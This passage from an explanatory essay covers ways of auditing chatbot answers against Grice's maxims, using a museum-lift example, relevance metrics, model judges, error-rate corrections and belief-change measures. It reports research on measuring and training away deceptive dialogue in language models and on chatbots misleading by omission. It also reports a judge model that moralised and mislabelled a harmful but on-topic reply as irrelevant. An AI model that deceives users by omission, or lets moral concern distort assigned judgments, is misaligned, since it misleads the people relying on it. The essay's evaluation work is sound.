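| C: open, but lift out of service | 2 | 1 | 0 bits |
| D: open, and the lift is working | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

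Unlike recall, this score ranks a false answer lowest, since D leaves the listener certain of the wrong state. It also gives A and B the same score, because every state on the list includes a lift, so "there is a lift" adds nothing. If the user also had to allow for a museum with no lift, there would be six equally likely states. A would still score −1, but B would drop to about −1.6.

Someone has to choose the list of states, and the choice affects every score. Researchers usually write such lists by hand, which limits these models to a few prepared examples. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, had language models suggest the alternatives instead. People rated the suggested phrasings about as natural as the researchers' own, though the language models were less dependable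 at evaluating alternatives. An auditor could likewise have a language model suggest possibilities she may have overlooked, then decide for herself which ones matter.

### Why a literal listener misses the fault in answer A

Answer A's score of −1 bit makes it look incomplete but harmless. The literal listener learns that the museum is open and still thinks the lift is equally likely to be working or broken. She would presumably call before setting out.

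The wheelchair user reads the answer differently because she knows that lifts usually work and assumes that anyone answering her question would mention a broken one. The Rational Speech Act model can represent both parts of her reasoning. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that the lift is working. She imagines a speaker who chooses each of answers A to D in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would assign to the truth after hearing it, with no penalty for longer answers.

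- If the lift were working, A and B would each give the truth a probability of 0.9, D would give it 1 and C would give it 0. The speaker would choose A with probability 0.9 / 2.8, or 32%.
- If the lift were out of service, A and B would each give the truth 0.1, C would give it 1 and D would give it 0. The speaker would choose A with probability 0.1 / 1.2, or 8%.

So a speaker who knows that the lift is working is nearly four times as likely to give answer A. This raises the user's confidence that the lift is working from 90% to 97%, even though answer A includes nothing about whether it works.

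If the museum was as likely to be open as closed, the true state had a probability of 5% before she read the answer, a score of −4.3 bits. Afterwards its probability is 2.8%, a score of −5.2 bits. On this measure, answer A leaves her worse informed than no answer would have.

The assumption that all states are equally likely hid this. If the lift is as likely to be working as not, the imagined speaker would choose A a quarter of the time whether or not it works, so the user would learn nothing from the choice. An auditor should therefore give the model realistic probabilities, such as how often lifts in public buildings are out of service.

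The calculation involves a speaker who wants to be understood, but this is a speaker the reader imagines. The auditor only has to think that a reasonable reader would treat the chatbot as if it had chosen its words this way, even if she doesn't believe it did.

The model has a weakness: it gives the same result for answers A and B, although the user may well notice the gap in B. Answer A has a sentence matching each part of her question, so she has no gap to notice.

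### Automatic relevance scores

An auditor with thousands of answers can't draw up a set of states for each one, so she may want a program to score relevance. Most available scores come from evaluating search engines and systems that write answers from search results. They tend to measure whether a text is on topic, which is easier to detect than whether it settles the question.

Upadhyay and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 4 for retrieved passages. A passage that is only related to the question gets 1, one that answers a single sub-question gets 2, one that answers two or three gets 3, and one that answers four or more gets 4. Their running example is a broad question about sport and society. A passage that covers only the social impact of sport gets 2. Another gets 4 because it touches on athletes' pay, business, social impact and the popularity of different sports, although part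 of it only announces what the writer will examine.

This scale suits a student who wants an overview, but it could fail the wheelchair user. Suppose a system finds an old visitor leaflet and the repair notice. The leaflet gives the opening days and mentions a lift, so it covers both parts of her question and gets a 3. The repair notice covers only one part and gets a 2. If the system chooses the page with the higher grade, it will use the leaflet and produce answer A.

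The instructions for the language models that assign these grades can lower the grade of a short notice further. A sub-question counts only if the passage covers it in detail, so a one-line notice might get 1 instead of 2. The models must also take off one grade if the passage contains some irrelevant material and two if it contains a lot. A page of museum history with the repair notice at the bottom could therefore get 0, the grade for a passage that has nothing to do with the question.

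Errors of this kind are hard to see in averages. Upadhyay and colleagues found that automatic and human grades ranked retrieval systems in much the same order but agreed less well on individual questions. Nugget scores show the same pattern.

RAGAs, one of the evaluation frameworks that Pradeep and colleagues mention, scores the relevance of the answer itself. A language model writes questions that the answer would fit, and a program measures how close they are in meaning to the user's question. From answer A, a model would probably write "Is the museum open on Monday, and does it have a lift?", which is almost exactly what the user asked. From answer C, it might write "When will the lift be back in service?" Answer A, the misleading one, could easily score higher than answer C, the good one, because it repeats the user's question as a statement.

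Galetzka and colleagues suggest a different comparison, which they place under Quantity: how much more probable a reply is after the question asked than after randomly chosen questions. A reply such as "Please see our website for details" is about equally probable after any question, so it would get a low score. This should flag stock phrases, but it would also flag "I don't know", which is sometimes the only honest reply. In their survey of work up to 2022, they found no automatic measure of whether a reply fits the conversation before it.

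None of these scores depends on how the reader will use the answer. An auditor can still use them to find replies that are plainly off topic, but she can learn very little from a high score. She would need to go back to the list of possibilities to see whether the reply ruled any of them out.

### Length, order and ambiguity

Answer E harms the person who has to read it. Grice thought that a speaker who is irrelevant or obscure mainly lets himself down, but that seems wrong for a chatbot, which doesn't have a reputation for good conversation to lose in the way a person does.

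An auditor can measure how badly E is ordered by counting the words before the last needed fact. Answer C is 16 words long. If E is 400 words long and doesn't mention the lift until its final sentence, the user has to read nearly all of it. The auditor can also calculate recall for the first 50 words alone, since many people read no further. C would still get its full score, but E would probably get zero. Measuring how much readers recover from a text like E would require experiments.

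The Rational Speech Act model penalizes length but doesn't specify the penalty per word. Answer A has 15 words and scores −1 bit before the penalty, while E has 400 words and scores 0, so E ranks above A unless the penalty is at least about 0.0026 bits per word. Most readers would probably call E tedious and A dangerous, and no single penalty per word can express that difference.

Unnecessary words can also mislead. Grice noted that a hearer may assume the extra information was included for a reason. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' test items, a friend is asked how Alex's performance went and replies that Alex produced a series of sounds roughly matching the score of an aria. Readers are supposed to infer that the singing was poor, because the friend would normally have said "Alex sang an aria". A chatbot may write the same sort of sentence simply because it is wordy. If it told the wheelchair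 user that the lift "has been known to carry passengers to the upper floor", she might well suspect a problem that didn't exist.

Evaluation often rewards length. Recall can't fall as an answer gets longer, and nugget scores measure only recall. The TREC evaluations limit answers to 400 words, but within that limit a system is not penalized for adding every fact it can find. According to Krause and Vossen, a 2014 review of programs that describe images found that researchers had also neglected Quantity. They had concentrated on whether descriptions were correct and relevant, and the programs produced too much detail.

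Model judges also tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares two answers and picks the better one. In 2024 its developers tested GPT-4 Turbo, changing only how wordy they asked it to be. Its win rate ranged from about 23% when they asked for concise answers to about 64% when they asked for wordy ones. They then introduced a statistical correction that estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. Newer judges may have less of this bias, but an auditor can easily test hers by giving it answer C alongside a padded version of C that adds no information and seeing which one it prefers.

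The judge may be partly right to prefer longer answers, since they often do contain more information. The padded version must therefore add words without adding facts. Correcting for length alone could penalise answer C for its clause about the lift, which makes it longer than B but also better.

Fluency is a poor measure of clarity. Galetzka and colleagues interpret the maxim of Manner as requiring fluent text, and they estimate fluency from the probability a language model assigns to the words. This detects broken grammar, but current chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes, and Answer E could be fluent throughout.

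Ambiguity is harder to score because almost every sentence has some. Even answer C leaves it unclear whether the lift will be running on the 20th or only from the 21st. This would affect a visitor coming on the 20th but doesn't affect one coming on the 14th. An auditor should list the plausible readings of a phrase and count the ambiguity as a breach only if those readings would lead the reader to do different things.

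The right wording also depends on the reader. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that norms change with the audience and its familiarity with the subject. "Vertical access is suspended pending remedial works" might be clear to a building manager. The wheelchair user would have to work out what it means, and a visitor who is still learning English might not be able to.

### Open refusals and silent omissions

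An answer may lack a needed fact and admit it, or lack the fact and give no sign of it. Grice called an open refusal *opting out*. A speaker opts out by saying, indicating or letting it become plain that he is unwilling to cooperate in the way a maxim requires. Here are three replies that the wheelchair user might get:

- "The museum is open on Monday. I can't answer questions about access to the building."
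- "The museum is open on Monday. I could not find out whether the lift is in service."
- "The museum is open on Monday."

In the first reply, the system opts out. In the second, it reports a clash between Quantity and Quality, because it lacks the evidence to say more. The third is answer B, which omits the lift without saying so. The first and third replies both have a recall of 1/3. The second has 2/3 if the auditor counts it as saying that there is a lift. But after either of the first two replies, the user knows what she still has to find out and can telephone the museum.

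An auditor should separately note whether an answer identifies its gaps. A general warning that some information may be missing doesn't count, and neither does a standing notice under the chat window.

An open refusal still fails to inform, and a chatbot could avoid every other breach by refusing difficult questions. A museum chatbot that never discussed access would be honest about its limits but no help to wheelchair users. The auditor should report how often a system refuses, and which questions it refuses, alongside the scores for the questions it answers. Otherwise, a system that answers only easy questions will look better than one that also attempts the difficult ones.

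She should also check whether a refusal is accurate. If the log shows that the system had retrieved the repair notice, "I could not find out whether the lift is in service" is false. "I can't answer questions about access to the building" might still be true, for instance if the museum had told its chatbot to leave such questions to the staff. In that case the chatbot would help the user more by adding a phone number for someone who can answer.

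## How reliably people and models judge maxim breaches

Many of these checks require judgment, such as deciding whether a detail was necessary or whether a phrase could confuse a reader. An auditor can check a few dozen answers herself, but for thousands she has to rely on other people or on a *model judge*, a language model that labels or scores another model's answers. She then needs to know how often these judges are wrong, and whether they flag too many breaches or too few.

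### From a maxim to a label

"Be relevant" is too vague for raters to apply consistently, so researchers write a *rubric*, which turns the maxim into a question with a fixed set of answers. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) splits relevance into two requirements, each with a yes-or-no rubric. One requires a response to address the other person's statements directly and helpfully. Its rubric gives the judge two examples of a "yes" and two of a "no". In one "no" example, a user asks who Jennifer Aniston's hairdresser is and gets a reply about how she wears her hair. The judge reads the examples and the conversation, then returns a label with a short explanation.

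The earliest work in Krause and Vossen's survey of research from 1990 to 2024 built Grice's maxims into programs. In 1990, for example, Ehud Reiter wrote rules for describing an object briefly, so that unnecessary words wouldn't suggest something false. Later researchers had people rate chatbot conversations on the maxims. By 2024, Yue and colleagues were testing whether language models could spot violations. Some models did better than others, but no maxim was significantly harder to judge than the rest.

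Rating a machine by the maxims makes sense only if its users expect it to follow them, and they seem to. Krause and Vossen report that users in a 2021 study by Laura Panfili and colleagues became frustrated when Amazon's voice assistant Alexa violated the maxims, and that violations of relevance annoyed them most. Panfili's team also proposed an extra maxim of "priority" to reflect the unequal standing of people and machines. In experiments, Baptiste Jacquet and colleagues found that people had more demanding conversations with a machine when it violated Relation and Quantity.

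However, two rubrics with the same heading can measure different things. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) gave a model judge separate instructions for each maxim. In *Applying the Gricean Maxims to a Human-LLM Interaction Cycle*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which ten communication experts, designers and frequent chatbot users reviewed real conversations. The participants extended each maxim to fit chatbots.

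| Maxim | 2024 rubrics | 2025 workshops | 2026 judge instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Factual, and supported by evidence where possible | Users can trust the answer and see why it is accurate | Gives explanations, rather than guesses or bare facts |
| Quantity | Enough information, without unnecessary details | Starts with a summary and lets users ask for more | Omits nothing critical and adds nothing unnecessary |
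| Relation | Addresses the other person's statements and stays on topic | Follows the user's goals through the whole conversation | Directly addresses what the question asks |
| Manner | Clear and organised, in language the recipient understands | Comes in the format the user needs | Clear, unambiguous, concise and organised |

A true answer that gives no source could pass the 2024 version of Quality and fail the 2025 version. If a company reports that its chatbot satisfies Quality 95% of the time, a reader can't tell what the figure means without seeing the rubric.

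Krause and Vossen also criticise the field for relying on simplified or yes-or-no versions of the maxims. With yes-or-no labels, answer E, which buries the notice about the lift under a long history, gets the same mark as an answer with one sentence too many. The lost detail matters less if the auditor uses the labels to find answers worth reading than if she publishes them as a score.

### An on-topic reply that a judge called irrelevant

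Miehling and colleagues made an early attempt to test model judges on the maxims. They added two maxims to Grice's four. *Benevolence* forbids causing harm or going along with harmful requests, and *transparency* requires openness about what the speaker knows, can do and is willing to discuss. The six maxims contained 13 requirements, but the researchers left out honesty because it is hard to evaluate, leaving 12.

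Three openly available models labelled 1,000 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset. Each model labelled every conversation five times, with different examples in the rubric, to make the result more stable. Two of the researchers labelled 50 of the conversations by hand for comparison.

In one conversation, a user asked which wires he could cut to mess with a car's engine, and the assistant told him. The reply was harmful but plainly on topic. The judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B, marked it as off topic, with the explanation that the user's intention might be harmful or illegal and the assistant should have raised this. Miehling and colleagues attribute such mistakes to training that makes models avoid harm, which they think has made the models moralise about everything. For all 12 requirements, this judge's labels were least accurate in conversations it had marked for going along with a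 harmful request.

Auditors often ask about one maxim at a time to avoid this kind of confusion, but it occurred here even though each rubric covered a single requirement. Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces random errors but not a bias that affects every attempt.

An auditor can test for this bias by giving the judge answers with a single known fault. Answer D is false, but it is relevant and clear, so a judge that calls it irrelevant is letting the falsehood affect its verdict on relevance. She should also include some uncomfortable subjects. If a visitor asks how to force open the doors of a stuck lift, an answer that explains how is dangerous but relevant.

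The hand-labelled sample was too small to measure accuracy precisely. If a judge agrees with people on 40 of 50 conversations, its real accuracy could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. About half of the 1,000 conversations also ended with the user's words, so the results aren't only about judging AI answers. Newer models may confuse harm with irrelevance less often, but an auditor would have to test the one she uses to find out.

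### A million answers and 150 checks

Pawar and colleagues applied their framework, FRANZ, on a much larger scale. They collected about 376,000 questions from Reddit communities linked to seven countries and had three small open models answer them, producing about 1.1 million answers. One of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged all the answers against each of Grice's four maxims.

Two people checked the judge's labels on 150 answers. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often they disagreed with each other.

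| Maxim | Labels the first checker accepted | Labels the second checker accepted | Labels on which the checkers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% | about 9% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% | about 15% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% | about 25% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% | about 17% |

Quality has the best figures, but Pawar and colleagues say that this label concerns whether an answer *appears* genuine and reliable, and that none of their maxim labels assesses factual correctness. In their instructions, they quote Grice's maxim against saying what one believes to be false, then tell the judge to pass answers that provide explanations and fail those that guess or state facts without explanation.

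Answer C gives two facts and explains neither, so a strict judge would fail it. The answer "The lift is working because engineers serviced it last week" could pass because it includes an explanation, even though it would send the wheelchair user to a broken lift. The acceptance rates of 94% and 92% therefore show that the checkers usually agreed with the judge about how reliable an answer sounded. Most answers passed, so a judge that passed everything might have agreed with the checkers almost as often.

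The Relation labels were much less dependable, and one checker rejected nearly half of them. This may be partly because the checkers and the judge had different instructions. The checkers were supposed to count an answer as relevant only if it addressed every aspect of the question, while the judge was supposed to look for answers that directly address what the question asks. Answer B directly answers the part about Monday but ignores the lift, so the judge and a checker could disagree about it even if both followed their instructions.

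The checkers saw each of the judge's labels before marking it correct or incorrect. People who see a label first may accept a doubtful one that they wouldn't have chosen themselves, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. It would have been safer to have the checkers label the answers before seeing the judge's labels.

The choice of judge also affected the labels. When Pawar and colleagues had Google's Gemma judge a test set with the same instructions, its labels matched Llama's 73% of the time. They found that Gemma responded to different wording and would need adapted instructions to match Llama's judgments. They describe the maxim results, especially those for Relation, as coarser than their other findings.

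### A judge that found fault almost everywhere

People and models can also differ in how readily they find fault. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this with short dialogues between people, such as one in which a friend answers a question about a talent show. Some replies were straightforward, and others were irrelevant, oddly worded, too brief or too long. Participants read one of Grice's nine specific maxims, phrased as an assumption about the speaker, and decided whether the reply violated it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same task.

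The model flagged almost every maxim as violated, whatever the reply. People were much more reluctant to flag violations, and for every type of reply they most often reported none. They reported the fewest violations for the straightforward replies but didn't distinguish clearly between the other types. Manner was the maxim they most often marked as violated for most types of reply, but not for the oddly worded replies, where one would most expect it.

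GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current judges. The human results are harder to dismiss, although the sample was modest. After exclusions, 86 people judged five replies each, which gave about ten judgments for every combination of reply and maxim. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that maxim violations may rest on information that neither people nor models can easily put into words.

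Grice's theory offers another possible explanation. When Betsy is asked about Alex's performance and says that Danny's was excellent, the listener may gather that she would rather not discuss Alex. Someone who takes this hint may feel that Betsy cooperated, and so report no violation. An auditor who counts a chatbot's apparent hints as breaches needs to say so in her rubric, because human raters may otherwise excuse them.

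A judge may do better with a more specific question and more relevant information. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that many were better at judging whether language was appropriate than at producing appropriate language. One task used questions that contained a false assumption, such as how old the current king of France is. The judge received the question, a statement of the false assumption and an answer, and had to judge whether the answer accepted the assumption.

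Those judges didn't have to discover the false assumption, which probably made their task easier. Only three of the 14 models took this test. An auditor can give her judge the same advantage. If a visitor asks which gallery is nearest the lift, she can tell the judge that the lift is out of service and ask only whether the reply treats it as working.

Sieker and Zarrieß also found that judging an item correctly didn't reliably predict that a model would answer the same item well. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is good at recognising cooperative answers will also give them.

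### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 30% of a chatbot's answers as breaches. It catches 80% of real breaches, but it also wrongly flags 20% of sound answers. The true rate of breaches is then

(flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) ≈ 0.17

So about 17% of the answers are breaches, a little over half of what the judge reported. The calculation is easier to follow with 1,200 answers:

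| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound answers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total | 360 | 840 | 1,200 |

More than half of the flagged answers are sound, because sound answers outnumber breaches by five to one and 20% of them are wrongly flagged. A chatbot that never breached a maxim would have its answers flagged at the same rate.

Judge errors can also distort a comparison between two chatbots. Suppose a second chatbot has the same true rate of 17%, but its style leads the judge to wrongly flag only 10% of its sound answers. The judge would then flag about 22% of its answers overall, compared with 30% for the first chatbot, and the second would look clearly better. An auditor therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each chatbot.

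The correction also requires good estimates of those errors. If people check 100 sound answers and the judge flagged 20 of them, the real false-flag rate could plausibly be between 13% and 29%. The corrected rate of breaches would then be between about 2% and 25%, even if the catch rate were known exactly. The range is wide because the flagged share of 30% is so close to the false-flag rate.

An auditor can avoid part of this problem by having people check some of the flagged answers and some of the unflagged ones from the chatbot she is auditing. In the example, they would find that about 44% of the flagged answers are breaches, as are about 5% of the unflagged ones. The true rate is then

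0.30 × 0.44 + 0.70 × 0.05 ≈ 0.17

This method depends on the human labels being right, but she doesn't have to assume that the judge makes the same mistakes here as it did in an earlier test.

The acceptance figures from FRANZ can't be used in either calculation, because they combine flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose a judge flags 30 of 100 answers, and a checker accepts 71 of the 100 labels, the share that the first checker accepted for Quantity. There is only one real breach if the other 29 labels are all false flags, and there are 59 if they are all breaches that the judge missed. The same acceptance figure therefore fits true rates from 1% to 59%.

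Pawar and colleagues did separate the "yes" and "no" labels for another trait, whether an answer generalises about a cultural group. Both checkers accepted 71% of the "yes" labels but at least 98% of the "no" labels. The combined figure for the maxims may hide a similar difference.

All 150 checked answers also came from Llama, so the study doesn't establish how well the judge handled the other two models. The judge generally rated Gemma best at following the maxims. That may well be right, but some of Gemma's lead could come from a style that the judge misread less often.

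### What disagreement between raters means

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but people often disagree, so it is unfair to expect a judge to match every human label. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, the judge agreed with people on 82.6% of pass-or-fail labels, while people agreed with one another on 79.3%.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by measuring how far two raters exceed chance agreement, as a share of the most they could exceed it. In *MSI-Bench*, the judge passed 60.2% of the items and people passed 61.9%. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would have agreed about 52.4% of the time, so

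kappa = (0.826 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) ≈ 0.63

The human raters agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.56. By this measure, the judge was about as good as one more human rater. Agreement doesn't show that either was right, since the judge and the raters can make the same mistake. The raters also saw the evidence the judge had quoted, which may have brought their labels closer to its own.

Narrow questions can produce better agreement than broad ones. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), a journalist and two linguistics students labeled about 800 turns from courtroom cross-examinations. They agreed well on whether a witness's reply violated a maxim, but much less on the outcome of the exchange, and the reasons they gave matched completely in only 29% of cases. They had training and written guidelines, which may be why they did better with the maxims than the online participants in the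 talent-show study.

When raters disagree, an auditor should find out why before she chooses a label. She can have each rater judge the same answers again a week later, since a careless rater will often contradict himself. She can also ask the raters for their reasons. If one rater marks answer B as irrelevant because it ignores the lift, and another calls it relevant but incomplete, they have noticed the same fault, and a clearer rubric would probably get them to agree.

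Careful raters with a clear rubric sometimes still understand an answer differently. If seven out of ten raters notice that answer B leaves out the lift, but the other three take it as a yes to the whole question, a majority vote would record that the answer doesn't mislead. But under the Federal Trade Commission's test, a practice is misleading if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable people, and three in ten could well be enough. The auditor should report the split, because it is evidence of how different readers may understand the answer.

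### Judging answers across cultures

Readers' expectations also vary between cultures. In 1976, the linguist Elinor Ochs Keenan questioned whether Grice's maxims are universal, based on her observations of Malagasy speakers in Madagascar. She reported that people routinely gave less information than they had, and that listeners didn't take this to mean the speaker knew nothing more. Krause and Vossen cite later work on Indonesian, Nigerian and Moroccan conversation, where politeness and social expectations affect how people apply the maxims.

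This affects what an answer conveys as well as how polite it seems. The wheelchair user expects anyone answering her question to mention a fault, so she takes answer A to mean that she can use the lift. A reader who doesn't expect people to volunteer such information might draw no conclusion and telephone the museum. Even careful raters can therefore get an answer's implications wrong if they don't share its readers' expectations.

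Model judges can have the same problem. Pawar and colleagues warn that their judge may mark indirectness, elaboration or hedging as a breach in communities where these are appropriate, so they compare models only within a country and don't treat a country's higher breach rate as evidence of worse answers.

Comparing models within a country removes the bias only if it affects every model equally. A model that had learned a community's indirect style would score lower than one that wrote bluntly. Pawar and colleagues found little connection between following the maxims and sounding like a member of the community, which suggests this effect may have been small, but the same judge model labelled both. The questions came from Reddit, whose users tend to be younger and fluent in English and may not represent each country's wider population.

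An auditor can recruit raters from the communities that use the chatbot and let them help write the rubric. She will probably need them more for some maxims than for others. Raters almost anywhere could check whether an answer mentions that the lift is out of service, but raters from those communities should judge whether two sentences of apology before the bad news are padding or ordinary courtesy.

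## Measuring what the recipient comes to believe and do

When raters disagree about whether answer B misleads, they are disagreeing about how other people will read it. An auditor can test this by showing recipients a question and an answer, and measuring what they believe or decide to do before and after they read the answer. She still has to know the facts, but she doesn't have to judge what the text conveys or what the system intended.

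### Scoring a change of belief

Suppose the wheelchair user initially thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she can reach the upper floor by lift on Monday. Answer A would raise this to 0.95, while answer C would lower it to 0.02. She can't in fact do so, so the correct value is 0. The auditor can apply the squared error from the Brier score to her probability rather than the system's.

| | Her probability | Squared error |
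|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After answer A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| After answer C | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

Answer A more than triples her error, although it got a perfect score when a checker took it claim by claim.

The auditor should report the error that remains after the answer as well as the change in error. Another visitor might start at 0.95 because lifts usually work, and stay at 0.95 after reading answer B. B looks harmless if the auditor reports only the change, which is zero, but the chatbot had the repair notice and left her as wrong as before.

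Asking about the belief beforehand can also affect the result. A reader who has just estimated the chance that a lift is working will look for the lift in the answer, and may notice that B doesn't mention it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy belief with GPT-4, and one condition moved the first rating to before they had elaborated on their belief. For the museum, it would be simpler to assign readers at random to answer A, B or C or to no answer, and ask each reader only once.

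A belief matters to the reader mostly because it affects what she does. If her confidence were 0.5, she would probably telephone the museum, but at 0.95 she wouldn't. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 might not change what she does. So the auditor should also ask what each reader would do next, which is close to the Federal Trade Commission's test for materiality.

### Tracking a listener's beliefs through a conversation

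*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied belief scoring to conversations between two language models. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows whether the house is big, is in a quiet neighbourhood, and has a garage, a basement and a backyard. In the other tasks, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players divide up books, hats and balls.

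Their listener holds a probability for each fact. At every turn the speaker can affirm a fact, deny it or leave it out. The listener is naive, which here means that it takes any stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, and updates its beliefs accordingly. In practice, a language model read the conversation and estimated what the listener believed. *Belief misalignment* is then

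(error after the last turn − error before the first turn) / number of speaker turns

The error is the distance between the listener's belief and the truth, added up over all facts. A positive score means the conversation moved the listener away from the truth.

To see which measure came closest to human judgment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 conversations were.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
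|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Size of belief changes, in either direction | 0.74 |
| Share of turns a model judge calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of turns a model judge calls false | 0.61 |
| Model judge's rating of deceptiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

Both measures of belief did better than the three that score the text, but belief misalignment beat the runner-up only narrowly. If each conversation counts as one observation, a correlation of 0.79 measured on 60 conversations could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from 0.67 to 0.87.

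The prompts also put the text-based measures at a disadvantage. Two measures asked the judge whether a response "intends to deceive", and the count of falsehoods asked about "deliberately" false information. A judge that sees only the text and the facts can't answer those questions well. Part of belief misalignment's advantage may therefore come from leaving intention out, and a judge asked only whether each turn was false might have done better.

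Adding up the errors across facts can hide a false belief about the one that matters, as the museum case shows. Suppose the user assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of three claims: the museum is open on Monday, it has a lift, and the lift is working. The first two are true and the third is false, so her total error is 1.5. Answer A makes her certain of the first two and raises her belief in the third to 0.95, so her total error falls to 0.95. Belief misalignment is −0.55, which counts as a move towards the truth. Even answer D, which states outright that the lift is working, would get −0.5 if she believed it completely. As with recall, the auditor should judge the deciding fact separately.

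Dividing by the number of turns can also hide harm, because a chatbot that takes ten turns to produce a false belief scores a tenth as much as one that produces the same belief in one turn.

One published example shows the weakness of scoring only changes in belief. A charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity has no full team and hasn't yet helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score of 0.25 to these omissions. But the donor believed from the start that the charity had a full team and had helped 100 children, and those beliefs never changed, so they add nothing to the score. The 0.25 comes from two sudden changes in the donor's modeled beliefs in the last turn, neither of which has much to do with what the worker left out. The donor stops believing in the kitchen, which the whole conversation has been about, and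 starts believing that the charity has high running costs.

The example shows that these are a model's guesses about a listener's beliefs. The formal listener also treats the facts as independent, so a statement that a museum has a lift wouldn't raise the probability it assigns to the lift working. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that real listeners connect facts, and describe a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly concludes that it has many bedrooms. They left such connections out because human raters would have found the conversations harder to judge.

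They then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to sell houses while keeping its belief misalignment score low. The trained model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-following version, which they report as a 77.6% reduction in deception. Its task success also fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which they don't consider a significant sacrifice. Another of their methods, ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations, lowered the score to 0.25 and kept task success at 0.52.

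The 77.6% reduction in deception is hard to interpret because the published scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the house task, the original scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer exactly as wrong as before would score about 0.67. On that assumption, even the untrained model brought buyers closer to the truth on average, and the trained one brought them closer still. That is a real improvement, but "less deception" is an odd description of it. The same measure served as both the training reward and the final score, so the model may partly have learned what works on this particular listener.

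### Three directors and a builder

A recipient's actions can be scored in a similar way to her beliefs. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had language models build a structure out of virtual Lego blocks. Three *directors* each see one side of the target structure and send written instructions. A *builder*, which cannot see the target, follows one instruction per turn by placing or removing a block. All four can see the board. After 20 turns, the researchers count the blocks that are in the right place.

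The researchers generated the structures themselves, so they knew exactly what each director could see. An instruction to place a red block is accurate if there is a red block in that director's view, and nobody has to ask whether the director meant to help. (VanderHoeven and colleagues call every breach a "flouting", including accidental ones, and attribute no intent to the models.)

Some boards were partly built at the start, so the table gives the percentage-point gain in correctly placed blocks. The same model played every role. The ranges in the last two rows cover three versions of the builder's prompt: no special instruction, an instruction to take messages literally, and an instruction to think about what the directors meant.

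| Who can see what | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A single builder sees all three sides | +62.4 | +63.5 |
| Directors and builder all see all three sides | +10.1 | +16.1 |
| Each director sees one side; builder can test moves first | +5.8 to +8.7 | +6.5 to +8.3 |
| Each director sees one side; builder can't test moves | −0.1 to +2.3 | +2.5 to +3.9 |

The single builder nearly finished every structure, so the puzzle itself wasn't too hard. But the single builder also had a program that offered it three correct moves at each step, and the teams didn't, so the need to communicate may not explain the whole drop from 62 points to 10. Comparing the teams with each other is safer. Hiding the directors' views from one another roughly halved the gain for GPT-5.4-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini, the results varied so much between games that the difference could be chance.

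### The theorem and its ratio

VanderHoeven and colleagues also offer a theorem connecting successful instructions with Grice's maxims. Let U be the facts that an instruction conveys, D the facts in the director's view, and W the facts already true on the board. An instruction is *fully actionable* if it meets two conditions:

- *Admissibility*: everything in U is also in D, and at least one fact in U is not yet in W.
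- *Recoverability*: |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D \ W)| = 1.

The numerator is the number of conveyed facts that are true of the director's view. The denominator counts everything that is either conveyed or in the director's view but not yet shown on the board. According to the theorem, an instruction meets both conditions exactly when it satisfies all four groups of maxims.

Suppose four blocks in a director's view are still missing from the board, and count each block as one fact.

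| What the instruction conveys | Recoverability |
|---|---|
| Two of the four missing blocks | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| The same two, and a block that isn't in the view | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| The same two, and two blocks already in place | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| One missing block, described perfectly | 1/4 = 0.25 |

If an instruction conveys only true and new facts, the ratio equals the recall of needed facts. Adding an invented block lowers the ratio, as it should, but repeating what everyone can already see raises it. In the appendix's proof, only facts outside the speaker's view count as padding. VanderHoeven and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a speaker may mention an old block to show where a new one goes. That is a good reason not to penalise repetition, but hardly a reason to reward it. An auditor who wants to catch padding should use precision instead.

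A different problem appears in the last row of the table, where an instruction that perfectly describes one missing block scores only 0.25, even though the builder can place only one block per turn and can't use more. To score 1, a director would have to describe in one message everything left to build. According to the appendix, directors don't usually do this, but its adjustment only removes facts that earlier messages covered.

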